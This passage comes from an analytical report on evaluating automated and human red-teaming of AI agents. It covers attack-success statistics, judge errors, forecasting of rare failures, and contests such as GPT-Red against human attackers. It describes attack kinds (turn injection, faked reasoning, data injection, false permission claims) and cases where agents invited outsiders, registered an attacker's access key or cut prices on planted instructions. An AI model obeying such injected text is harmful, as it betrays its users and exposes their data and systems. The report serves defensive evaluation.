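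One solution is to build scenarios in which the tester knows the answer, like the one where the enemy wanted a fuel depot left out of the summary. This does not work for questions of judgement, such as whether a brigade is preparing to withdraw, because competent analysts can read the same papers and disagree. A tester could ask several analysts to answer from the papers without the attack, and count an attack as successful only if it pushes the agent's answer outside the range of the analysts' answers. This would miss any attack that moves the answer within that range, and such a shift may be all that an enemy needs.

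A model judge cannot reliably fill the gap. In Ghafouri's study, misreported values were the hardest errors to catch. The judges flagged only 49 per cent of them on average, although they had been given the correct value. In nine of 40 reviewed "safe" verdicts, the judge's own explanation noted that the value contradicted the record. Scores for confusion are therefore less trustworthy than scores for hijacking, and reporting a single ASR for both hides the difference.

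### Counting attempts and scenarios

The attack success rate (ASR) per scenario, unlike the ASR per attempt, can only rise as the attacker makes more attempts, so it means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts. ASR@*k* includes this number, as it is the share of scenarios broken at least once within *k* attempts.

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent of each other, then

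ASR@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

because (1 − *p*)ᵏ is the chance that all *k* attempts fail. With *p* at 0.05 per cent, a single attempt almost never works, but 1,000 attempts break about 39 per cent of scenarios.

The average success rate per attempt can be badly misleading if some scenarios are weaker than others. Suppose 5 per cent of attempts succeed in one scenario out of 100, and none succeed in the other 99. The average across all scenarios is 0.05 per cent per attempt.

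| Attempts per scenario | All scenarios equally weak: share broken | One weak scenario in 100: share broken | Chance that the weak one has fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 5% |
| 14 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 51% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 1.0% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 1.0% | nearly 100% |

The formula greatly overstates how many scenarios will eventually see a successful attack, but a tester who looks only at the average would miss that one scenario is more likely than not to see one within 14 attempts. An enemy who can find that scenario, perhaps by rehearsing on a copy of the model, does not need to succeed in the other 99. Freenor and colleagues similarly note that two attack generators can have the same average ASR even though one produces more attacks that work reliably.

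The formula also fails for adaptive attackers, who use what they learn from earlier attempts in later ones. It is safer to measure ASR at several budgets and report all the results, as Damianakis and Psounis do. If the enemy has a copy of the model, the tester needs to state both the number of rehearsals on the copy and the number of attempts on the real system. An ASR for 500 attempts on the real system would not apply to an enemy who rehearses 500 times on the copy and then plants three documents.

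Judge errors also accumulate over many attempts. If a judge wrongly counts one in 1,000 failed attempts as a success, and its errors are independent, it will report 63 per cent of unbreakable scenarios as broken after 1,000 attempts each. Schwinn and colleagues found signs of this in Best-of-N, an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a request and counts a success if any of them works. In one comparison it had the highest ASR of the attacks they tested, but the lowest once they corrected for the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. Wu and Lim took a comparable precaution against lucky results during the search when they checked their final texts on Jev with new calls.

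### When no attack succeeds

The true success rate can be above zero even if every attempt in a test fails. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* attempts without a success, the tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 failed attempts the limit is 0.3 per cent, and lowering it to 0.05 per cent takes 6,000 failed attempts.

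The attempts must be independent samples of whatever the tester wants to measure. If 1,000 failed attacks are spread over 20 scenarios, the tester has sampled only 20 scenarios, and the share of scenarios that can be broken could still be as high as about 14 per cent. The judge must also be able to detect successes. The worst judge in Gao's study had a recall of 6 per cent. If a judge with that recall reported no successes in 1,000 attempts, the true success rate could still be about 5 per cent.

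The rule also assumes that future attacks will come from the same source as the tested ones, which an enemy will violate. Suppose one generated attack in 5,000 works. A test of 1,000 would probably find none. An enemy who generated 50,000 and tried them on a copy of the system could expect to find about ten that worked, and would send only those. The test result would correctly describe random attacks from that generator, but it would be almost irrelevant to the threat from this enemy.

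### Forecasting rare failures

Some researchers try to predict failures that are too rare for a test to show. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model gives different replies to the same prompt. A prompt that failed once may still work one time in 10,000. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and they use the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger set. The method has four steps:

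1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every prompt in the test.
2. Convert each to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that scored at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters. For the most effective of 100,000 prompts, this is one in 100,000.

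The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the most effective of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time. Across all combinations of test size and forecast size, forecasts were that close 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. Even a forecast this rough can be useful, because the alternative is often a test that found nothing. Most of the forecasts concerned the probability of one particular sentence, which is quick to compute, but a smaller experiment with full replies also worked well.

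Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive attacker model on a fixed budget. They chose the better model 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent if they had always chosen the model that was more often better. When the choice made more than a 100-fold difference, the forecast-based choice was correct 79 per cent of the time.

Estimating very small probabilities by repetition is slow. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) speed it up by altering the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more often. They then give each reply a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write a harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a success.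 This let them estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an army could use it on an open-weight model but not on a commercial one it can reach only through an interface.

The same study shows that asking only once can miss many of the requests to which a model will eventually give a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6 per cent of requests when asked once. After 10,000 replies per request, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0 per cent of them and Qwen to 63.9 per cent. The true figures may be lower, because over that many replies even a very low rate of false alarms would add many requests to the total. The judge was StrongREJECT, which Schwinn and colleagues had also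 used to select replies, and people then labelled many of those replies harmless.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast ASR@*k* directly. They assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. After measuring ASR at *n* attempts, they predict it at a larger number *N* with

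ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*)(*n*/*N*)^*α*

where *α* comes from fitting the curve to the test results. A small *α* means that many requests are very hard to break, so success rises slowly. If 100 attempts break 40 per cent of requests and *α* is 0.4, the formula predicts 76 per cent after 1,000 attempts. The simple formula for independent attempts with equal chances would predict over 99 per cent.

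In the experiments, forecasts of the success rate after 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts, were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The ranking of attacks can also reverse as attempts increase. On GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was behind another after a single attempt but ahead after 15. However, the formula's predicted success rate always approaches 100 per cent as *N* grows, so it cannot represent a scenario in which the attack never succeeds, such as the 99 strong ones in the earlier example.

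All these forecasts, like the rule of three, assume that the future resembles the test. Jones and colleagues say that their attackers do not adapt and that they did not study changes in the kind of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), a later paper on the same method, explains that the forecast tends to be too low if a rare kind of input is missing from the test. An input that occurs once in 100 million prompts would probably not appear in a test of a million, but would appear about 100 times in ten billion. A document forged to fool one army's system is an extreme case, because it does not exist until an enemy writes it.

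### Comparing success rates from different tests

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two success rates makes sense only if both measure the same thing and each measures it accurately. Published comparisons often fail the first condition. One paper reported that its jailbreak succeeded on 89 per cent of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31 per cent for the token-level search GCG. The new method produced 392 replies per request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while GCG had only one reply per request. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so most of the gap could come from the extra attempts.

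When the researchers repeated part of that experiment, the success rate for single replies stayed near 20 per cent under most of the settings they tried. The rate for the best of 49 replies rose as they made the model's output more random. They also took the harmful requests from another study and sent each one, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B with high randomness. After 50 tries per request, they had at least one success on 83 per cent of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that study had reached 88 per cent, with a slightly different judge. A new attack should therefore have to succeed more often than sending the unmodified request the same number of times.

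Some of those requests were not harmful to begin with, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Ten were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one clearly did. The military equivalent would be an attack goal that no commander would mind an enemy achieving, such as adding a harmless line to a summary.

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still report different attack success rates (ASRs) when the true rates are the same. Suppose half of the attacks on each model succeed. On the first model, the judge correctly identifies 76 per cent of successes but wrongly flags 16 per cent of failures as successes. On the second, it identifies 90 per cent of successes and wrongly flags 30 per cent of failures. The judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both models, but it reports an ASR of 46 per cent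 for the first and 60 per cent for the second. Something similar happened with Claude 2.1, which had a safe way of responding that judges often misclassified as compliance. This was rare with other models.

A defence can also score better because it resembles the judge. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues) describes the extreme case of a defence that runs the judge on its own output and blocks whatever the judge flags. It would get a perfect score no matter how much harmful material the judge missed.

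The common tests planned for MYSTIC DEPOT would set the scenarios, the number of attempts allowed and the counting method, which would meet the first condition. To meet the second, the harness would also need hand-labelled results from every vendor's model, because a judge that is accurate on one model may not be accurate on another.

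## Checking automated attackers against human ones

Even with an accurate judge, a low attack success rate (ASR) may only mean that the attacker was weak. Testers can check by running a stronger attacker against the same targets. Until recently the strongest attackers were people, so most checks on automated attackers compare them with human ones.

### Twelve defences and a human contest

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025; USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested with fixed lists of known attacks or with general-purpose search methods on small budgets. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used much more computing power, and they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time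 against most of the twelve.

Much of this work was automated. For four of the defences, the researchers trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, and they also tried GCG, a token-level search, on one of those. For the other eight, which protect agents from prompt injection, they used a search program. A language model rewrote earlier attempts, and a second model scored the results from 1 to 10. The program kept the best attempts in a grid, much as Rainbow Teaming does, and could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

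The table compares this search with the fixed attack that comes with the AgentDojo benchmark, by the share of scenarios each one broke. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions, sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and PIGuard and Model Armor are filters that look for injections.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
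|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |

On GPT-5 Mini the fixed attack never worked, with or without a defence. A tester who used only that attack would have seen no difference between a set-up that the search broke in 47 per cent of scenarios and one it broke in 75 per cent.

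The search also succeeded more often when it was given details of the defence. One defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls as before. Without a description of MELON, the search still broke 76 per cent of scenarios on Llama-3.3-70B. When the researchers supplied one, the search soon found injections that had no effect during the summary run, and its success rate rose to 95 per cent.

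The human part was an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants typed an injection into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, received an automatic verdict and tried again. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Together they solved every challenge, and because shorter attacks scored more points, people often kept working on a challenge after they had solved it.

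Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the search program on 29 scenarios. Together, the contestants broke all 29, while the program broke 69 per cent. This comparison favours the crowd, because a success by any one of several hundred people counted, whereas the program had a single run at each scenario. The researchers expect that several independent runs would have raised its score. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. In 2025, a good program was roughly as strong as a good individual and weaker than a crowd. The researchers saw no strategy in the program's attacks that was not already in the literature or online.

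The contest's success rates per attempt are much less informative. In one task on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3 per cent of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8 per cent with it. A filter is very unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so the difference more likely comes from who submitted attacks and how much they had already learned.

### Scripts on a hacking platform

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzes records from Crucible, a public platform where people try to extract secrets from protected language models. The records cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and did the study, also builds automated attack tools.

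The researchers counted each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users solved the challenge in 69.5 per cent of the cases that involved any automation and in 47.6 per cent of those done entirely by hand. "Automation" here mostly means that a person wrote a script, so the study compares people who used scripts with people who did not. In 187 of the 347 automated cases, the user had also worked by hand. Users solved the challenge in 63.1 per cent of these mixed cases and in 76.9 per cent of the purely automated ones.

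Users chose their own methods, which makes the gap hard to interpret. People who can write an attack script are probably more skilled and determined than the average user, which would exaggerate the benefit of automation. But people also turn to scripts when a challenge is hard, which would hide some of the benefit. This self-selection also affects the solving times. Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6 minutes, but few people would write a script for a challenge they could solve by hand in two minutes.

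Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. Part of this difference comes from how Mulla and colleagues sorted the sessions. They first labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, then used a classifier and two language models for the less obvious cases. Still, persistence mattered. One script sent 614 requests to a chatbot that guarded a database table, and only the last, which misspelled the table's name, got the contents. On another challenge, a person got a secret in 12 tries by presenting it as the answer to a riddle.

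### The public contest on indirect injection

The largest human test of indirect injection is a contest run by Gray Swan, a red-teaming company, with AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. IPI Arena, the 41-scenario benchmark on which Damianakis and Psounis tried AutoPI, came from this contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000.

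Contestants saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to cause. In most scenarios they also had to keep the agent's final answer free of any sign that something was wrong. A program checked the action, and a model judge checked the answer. Contestants could make only one injection per conversation, so they could not build up an attack over several turns.

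About 3 per cent of the contestants' attempts succeeded, 8,648 in all. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But together the contestants found a working attack for 13 of 37 scenarios on Opus 4.5 and for all 37 on Gemini. Successes on each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of attacks that worked.

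These figures have weaknesses as a measure of human ability. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity, and all contestants could choose which scenarios and anonymous models to attack. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once during the contest, and many of the successful attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model.

They then took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on the others. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on every other contest model. Qwen3 VL was a much weaker target, and none of the sampled attacks that had broken it worked on Opus 4.5. So an enemy who cannot identify or copy the model on a closed network might do better to rehearse on the most resistant model available than on an easy one.

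### GPT-Red in a replica of the contest

OpenAI rebuilt the contest internally and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues announced in July 2026 that GPT-Red had succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios and people in 13 per cent. They also tested GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. It did about as well as people when it had to write one attack without trying it out, and much better, though not as well as GPT-Red, when it could test drafts on the target first.

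The human figure of 13 per cent probably understates what the contestants achieved as a group. The contest's benchmark keeps at most nine successful attacks per model and scenario, and it contains 109 against GPT-5.1, so people must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32 per cent. Wallace and colleagues call their measure an average ASR, so 13 per cent may be the success rate of individual human attacks, not the share of scenarios that anyone broke. OpenAI may also have used only some of the scenarios. GPT-Red's lead looks large either way, but the 84 and 13 per cent figures do not compare it with the contestants' best combined efforts.

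The conditions differed in other ways too, mostly in GPT-Red's favour:

- **Feedback.** GPT-Red could test drafts on the target and get detailed results back, which can include comments from model judges. Contestants saw the agent's responses and could ask for a verdict.
- **Attention.** GPT-5.1 joined the contest late and received fewer attempts than any other model.
- **Practice.** GPT-Red had trained against earlier OpenAI models, possibly including GPT-5.1 itself, although the scenarios were new to it. Contestants did not know whose model they were attacking.
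- **Concealment.** OpenAI's announcement does not mention the rule that the agent's answer must hide the attack.

Wallace and colleagues add that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people at everything, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not produce. Both found one important kind of attack, faked reasoning, at around the same time. GPT-Red discovered it in training, and it had the highest success rate, 4.3 per cent, of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified in the contest.

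### Attacks over several rounds

In 2024 people were still clearly better than software at jailbreaking models. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues asked experienced red-teamers to attack defended versions of Llama-3-8B through a chat window. They compared the results with those of six automated attacks, including PAIR and GCG, on the same 240 harmful requests. In the combined column, a request counts as broken if any of the six attacks worked.

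| Defence | People | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |

Each person had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three people could try the same one. They could also hold a conversation, while the automated attacks had to succeed with a single message. Since 92 per cent of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn, the study cannot separate the advantage of being human from that of having several turns. Li and colleagues warn against reading it as a one-to-one comparison. But it does show that the automated tests then in use had missed most of the weaknesses in two of the three defences.

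Automated attackers can now use several rounds as well. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the ICML conference in 2026, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested three leading models as attackers against three as targets in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could change its approach after seeing each response. The target kept no memory of earlier rounds, so the attacker could not persuade it gradually, as a person can in a long conversation.

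In the first round, between 0 and 1 per cent of attacks succeeded. After 15 rounds, the attackers had succeeded in between 8.3 and 19.0 per cent of runs. Repetition alone, without any learning, could account for much of the rise, because fifteen independent tries with a 1 per cent chance each would succeed at least once about 14 per cent of the time. Wallace and colleagues tested the effects of repetition and learning separately, on tasks where the attacker had to make a model break its developer's instructions. An attacker that saw the result of each query before writing the next did better than one that made the same number of independent tries, and its lead grew with the number of queries.

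The benchmark's results also support using more than one attacker. Together, the three attackers found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one found alone. The targets also had different weaknesses. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall success rates, at 8.3 and 11.1 per cent, but in one scenario they succeeded 60 per cent of the time on Opus and 7 per cent on GPT-5.4. That scenario had few runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, an army that chose between the two models on their overall rates could miss a weakness that mattered for its own use.

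### Strong and weak attackers

Automated attackers now do better than people on some well-defined tasks, where the goal and the place for the attack are fixed, a judge can recognise success, and the attacker can practise on the target. The evidence for this is good but imperfect. Chouldechova and colleagues say two success rates should be compared only if they measure the same thing, and every comparison here between people and software falls short of that standard because of its number of tries, its feedback or its choice of participants. They also regard manual red-teaming as critical for finding new kinds of attack, an ability that a contest with fixed scenarios hardly measures.

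It is fairly clear that a weak attacker's failure is no evidence of safety. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that turns untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it, because models are less likely to obey instructions in images. They used fixed attack templates, two adaptive automated attackers and seven paid experts, who worked for 144 hours in total at a cost of about $20,000. On Claude Haiku 4.5 without the defence, the templates succeeded in 1.5 per cent of AgentDojo cases. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the pooled attacks from the software and the experts succeeded in 97.6 per cent. Some of this increase arises because a pool gets many more tries at each case, but an enemy would have many tries too. With the defence, the pooled attacks still succeeded in 9.5 per cent of cases, so the defence helped a great deal but did not make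 the agent safe.

Old human attacks also lose their value as a test. When OpenAI replayed the contest's attacks on GPT-5.6, all of them failed except one that the judge had wrongly counted as a success. GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios and succeeded in just under 4 per cent of attempts, so a tester with only the old attacks would have missed these weaknesses. The attacker that Yin and colleagues trained succeeded far more often against Luna, one of the GPT-5.6 models, on a different benchmark.

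### A state with months to prepare

None of these studies tests a system against an adversary like a foreign intelligence service. The experts who attacked the picture defence worked a combined 18 eight-hour days, and the red-teamers in 2024 had half an hour per request. The contest on indirect injection lasted three weeks and has run again several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week prize competition for attacks on agent software in commercial use, which it calls the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far. One co-sponsor is Reflection, which is among the companies with a Pentagon agreement for classified networks.

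A state could also recruit people who know the subject. To forge a supply report, for example, it could use an officer who has written real ones. Li and colleagues asked red-teamers with no technical training in biosecurity to recover biological knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. The red-teamers struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit and stopped after 240 hours of work in total. The red-teamers then recovered the answers to 51.2 per cent of 43 questions, compared with 25.6 per cent for six automated attacks combined. The researchers suggest that attackers may need expertise in the field to do better.

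GPT-Red's attack on the vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office came closest to the way a state might prepare. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation that closely matched it. It then achieved all three of its goals against the live agent, getting it to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI supplied the simulation, but an enemy would have to build its own from whatever it could learn about the target. No published comparison measures how good such a copy would be after several months of work.

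The human contests were easier than a real attack in one respect. Contestants could fail thousands of times on the target itself, whereas a state that plants three forged documents needs one of those three to work.

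## What automated attack generation leaves untested

The contests between software and people set the goals and the places for the attack beforehand. A generator can do well under those conditions without ever trying the attack an enemy would use. Some of its blind spots come from the kinds of attack it tries, and others from the model that writes the attacks or the goals testers give it.

### The weakest kind of attack

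An enemy needs only one kind of attack to work, so what matters is how the target copes with the kind it handles worst. Damianakis and Psounis express this as an inequality. Let *C* be the set of all kinds of attack, and let *R*(*c*) be the share of scenarios in which the target survives the best possible attacker confined to kind *c*. For a test that tries only a smaller set of kinds, *S*,

min { *R*(*c*) : *c* in *S* } ≥ min { *R*(*c*) : *c* in *C* }

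A test measures the target's lowest survival rate among the attack types it includes, which may be higher than the lowest rate across all attack types. Suppose a target survives false claims of authority in 90 per cent of scenarios, disguised text in 80 per cent and forged conversation turns in 40 per cent. A test without forged turns would put the minimum at 80 per cent.

Even the target's true lowest survival rate against any one kind of attack can overstate its robustness, because different kinds may make it fail in different scenarios. If one kind makes the target fail in 40 per cent of scenarios and another in a different 30 per cent, the lowest rate is 60 per cent, but the target survives in only 30 per cent of scenarios against an enemy who uses both.

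A general automated attacker can miss many attacks that a narrower one finds. Damianakis and Psounis cite a case from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which a general adaptive attacker broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40 per cent of scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. An attacker confined to turn injection, which disguises planted text as part of the conversation's own structure, broke it in 64 per cent. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that a general search does not exhaust any single technique. It probably spends too few attempts on each one to find the wording that works.

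A tester could cover every kind of attack by running a separate attacker confined to each one. With 150 attempts for each of the 34 techniques in the PIAtlas taxonomy, that would take 5,100 attempts per scenario, nearly ten times as many as AutoPI's full sweep. Using several different attackers takes fewer attempts and still finds some techniques that a single attacker misses. AutoPI's sweep succeeded with more techniques than the three other attackers combined, but three techniques, including emotional appeals, worked only when the other attackers used them.

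Neither remedy covers kinds of attack missing from the list. Rando and colleagues contrast language models with older work on image classifiers, where researchers agreed to let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. That limit was artificial, but it gave everyone the same space to search. Text has no comparable limit, so nobody can show that a list of attacks is complete. PIAtlas grows as researchers catalogue new techniques, and AutoPI excludes altered images and strings found by token-level search.

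*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that plant data the agent fails to distinguish from trusted data. Most earlier research focused on planted instructions instead. The attacks made web agents, including Claude in Chrome, click where the attacker wanted, and made coding agents, including Codex and Gemini CLI, run the attacker's code. An attack generator that writes only instructions would leave this weakness untested.

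### Successes and distinct weaknesses

An attacker can have a high success rate but find few weaknesses, as AutoPI's trade-off between success and coverage showed. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a red-teaming system built at Google that searches for distinct weaknesses. The system first maps where an agent reads outside text and which tools the agent could use to do harm. One part, Explore, proposes tests on routes the system has not yet confirmed, while another, Exploit, repairs and extends promising tests. Each test combines a harmful consequence, a method and a place for the attack, and any combination that succeeds at least once counts as one weakness.

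Exploit alone had a slightly higher success rate than Explore alone but found only 24 weaknesses, compared with 81 for Explore. Exploit could work only on ideas from the initial mapping, so it had little chance of finding anything unexpected. The two parts together did best on both measures, with a success rate of 52.4 per cent and 96 weaknesses. The weakness counts depend on how finely the researchers divide consequences, methods and places, and one underlying fault may appear in several combinations.

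The choice of measure also affects which defence looks best. PIGuard, a filter, reduced ASPIRE's success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 52.4 to 42.0 per cent, the largest fall among three defences. MELON reduced it only to 51.0 per cent. But Damianakis and Psounis report that MELON removed more of the distinct weaknesses, 18.8 per cent compared with 12.5 per cent for PIGuard. None of the defences reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

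ASPIRE is also evidence that automated attackers can find attacks their designers did not list. In one test, it hid its text in the title of a chat channel that contained no messages. The agent read email addresses from the title and invited outsiders into the workspace. In another, the text presented registering an attacker's access key as part of a routine software set-up. The agent registered the key, which gave the attacker lasting access to private code. GPT-Red's discovery of faked reasoning is similar. These cases show that a generator can extend the list of known attacks, but they don't show how many are still missing.

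### Narrow attacks and narrow defences

Developers train models on the attacks that generators find, so a model can remain vulnerable to attacks that the generators miss. Damianakis and Psounis cite *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which added attacks from reinforcement learning to a model's adversarial training. These attacks clustered on two templates, and the success rate of a family of attacks that the model had not seen then rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. The rise is modest and comes from one experiment, but the training was meant to lower the success rate.

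Damianakis and Psounis report a similar problem with Claude Opus 5.5. When Anthropic trained the model to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted in. An officer who pastes a captured report into a chat window would be exposed to this weakness.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) compared Meta-SecAlign-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, the model it is based on, using 4,200 pairs of ordinary work emails. One email in each pair falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other had a neutral sentence in place of that claim. The user had asked only for a task such as a summary, so the assistant should not have sent anything.

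| Model | Replied to emails with a false claim | Replied to neutral emails |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.0% | 49.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 88.2% | 85.1% |

The model trained for security did much worse. The false claims made little difference to either model, so the training seems to have made the assistant more willing to send emails in general, rather than easier to deceive. The researchers suggest that the training may have been designed for a simpler setting in which outside text never justifies an action, whereas their system prompt allowed the assistant to act when appropriate.

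The training also made the model worse at reporting attacks. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave both models 4,300 injections written by people and asked them to flag anything suspicious, neither model sent an email, but Llama flagged 89.8 per cent of the injections and Meta-SecAlign 54.6 per cent. A test that counted only successful attacks would have scored the models equally. The difference matters to an intelligence unit because a flagged injection shows that an enemy is trying to deceive its systems.

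There is some evidence that more varied training helps. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026), a jailbreak study cited by Damianakis and Psounis, found that models resisted unseen attacks better when the same amount of training data covered more attack skills. Google rewards its automated attacker for fundamentally different techniques but not for new wordings. When GPT-Red narrowed to a few strategies against a single defender, OpenAI trained it against many. This did not fully solve the problem, since the attacker that Yin and colleagues trained still did well against Luna, a model hardened with GPT-Red's attacks.

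### The attacker's own ability

The results of an automated test also depend on the model that writes the attacks. He and colleagues varied this model, which the AutoPI study did not, and kept the same target, an agent built on Gemini 3.7 Flash. In the table, success is the share of tests in which the attack worked. The last column measures how evenly the successes were spread over different kinds of harm, from 0 (all of one kind) to 1 (perfectly even).

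| Attacker model | Success on AgentDojo | Success on AgentDyn | Variety of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 52.4% | 37.8% | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 26.5% | 42.3% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 24.8% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23.9% | 32.1% | 0.77 |

On AgentDojo, a tester who used DeepSeek would have reported less than half the success rate that an enemy with Gemini 3.7 Flash could achieve with the same software. On AgentDyn, the lightweight Flash-Lite had the highest success rate, but this may be because it chose easier tests. ASPIRE lets the attacker choose its own tests, and Flash-Lite's successes were concentrated on fewer kinds of harm.

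Gemini 3.7 Flash was also attacking a copy of itself. Its lead on AgentDojo could therefore come from general ability or from similarities in how it and the target process text, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Either way, an enemy who has downloaded an open-weight model can use it both to write attacks and to test them, so testers should also use the target model to generate attacks.

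An attacker's strength also depends on the software around its model. When He and colleagues removed ASPIRE's map of the agent, ASPIRE's success rate fell to zero. A memory of lessons from earlier runs added about seven percentage points on average. Training can matter more than size, since the attacker that did well against Luna was a small model. An enemy could therefore attack more effectively than the tester without having a stronger model.

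If the enemy has a stronger attacker than the tester, the tester's result is only a lower limit on the target's vulnerability. Testers can partly allow for this by running several attackers of increasing ability on the same fixed scenarios. If the success rate is still rising at the strongest attacker, a better-equipped enemy would probably do better still. If it has levelled off, the result is more reassuring, although a new technique could still change it. An outside tester cannot include GPT-Red in such a series unless OpenAI agrees to run it.

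### Goals nobody wrote down

Most generators receive a goal and look for text that achieves it. Gong and colleagues point out that a better search for wording shows how an attacker might achieve that goal, but not whether a different goal would have been easier. Their attacks that changed one detail of a correct answer had already exposed weaknesses that blatant demands missed. They also tested harmful additions, such as including the organiser's private phone number in an otherwise correct public announcement. On language tasks, these succeeded 1.7 to 17.3 percentage points more often than the blatant demands, depending on the model. The models ranked differently on the two sets of goals, so a buyer's choice could depend on which goals the tester included.

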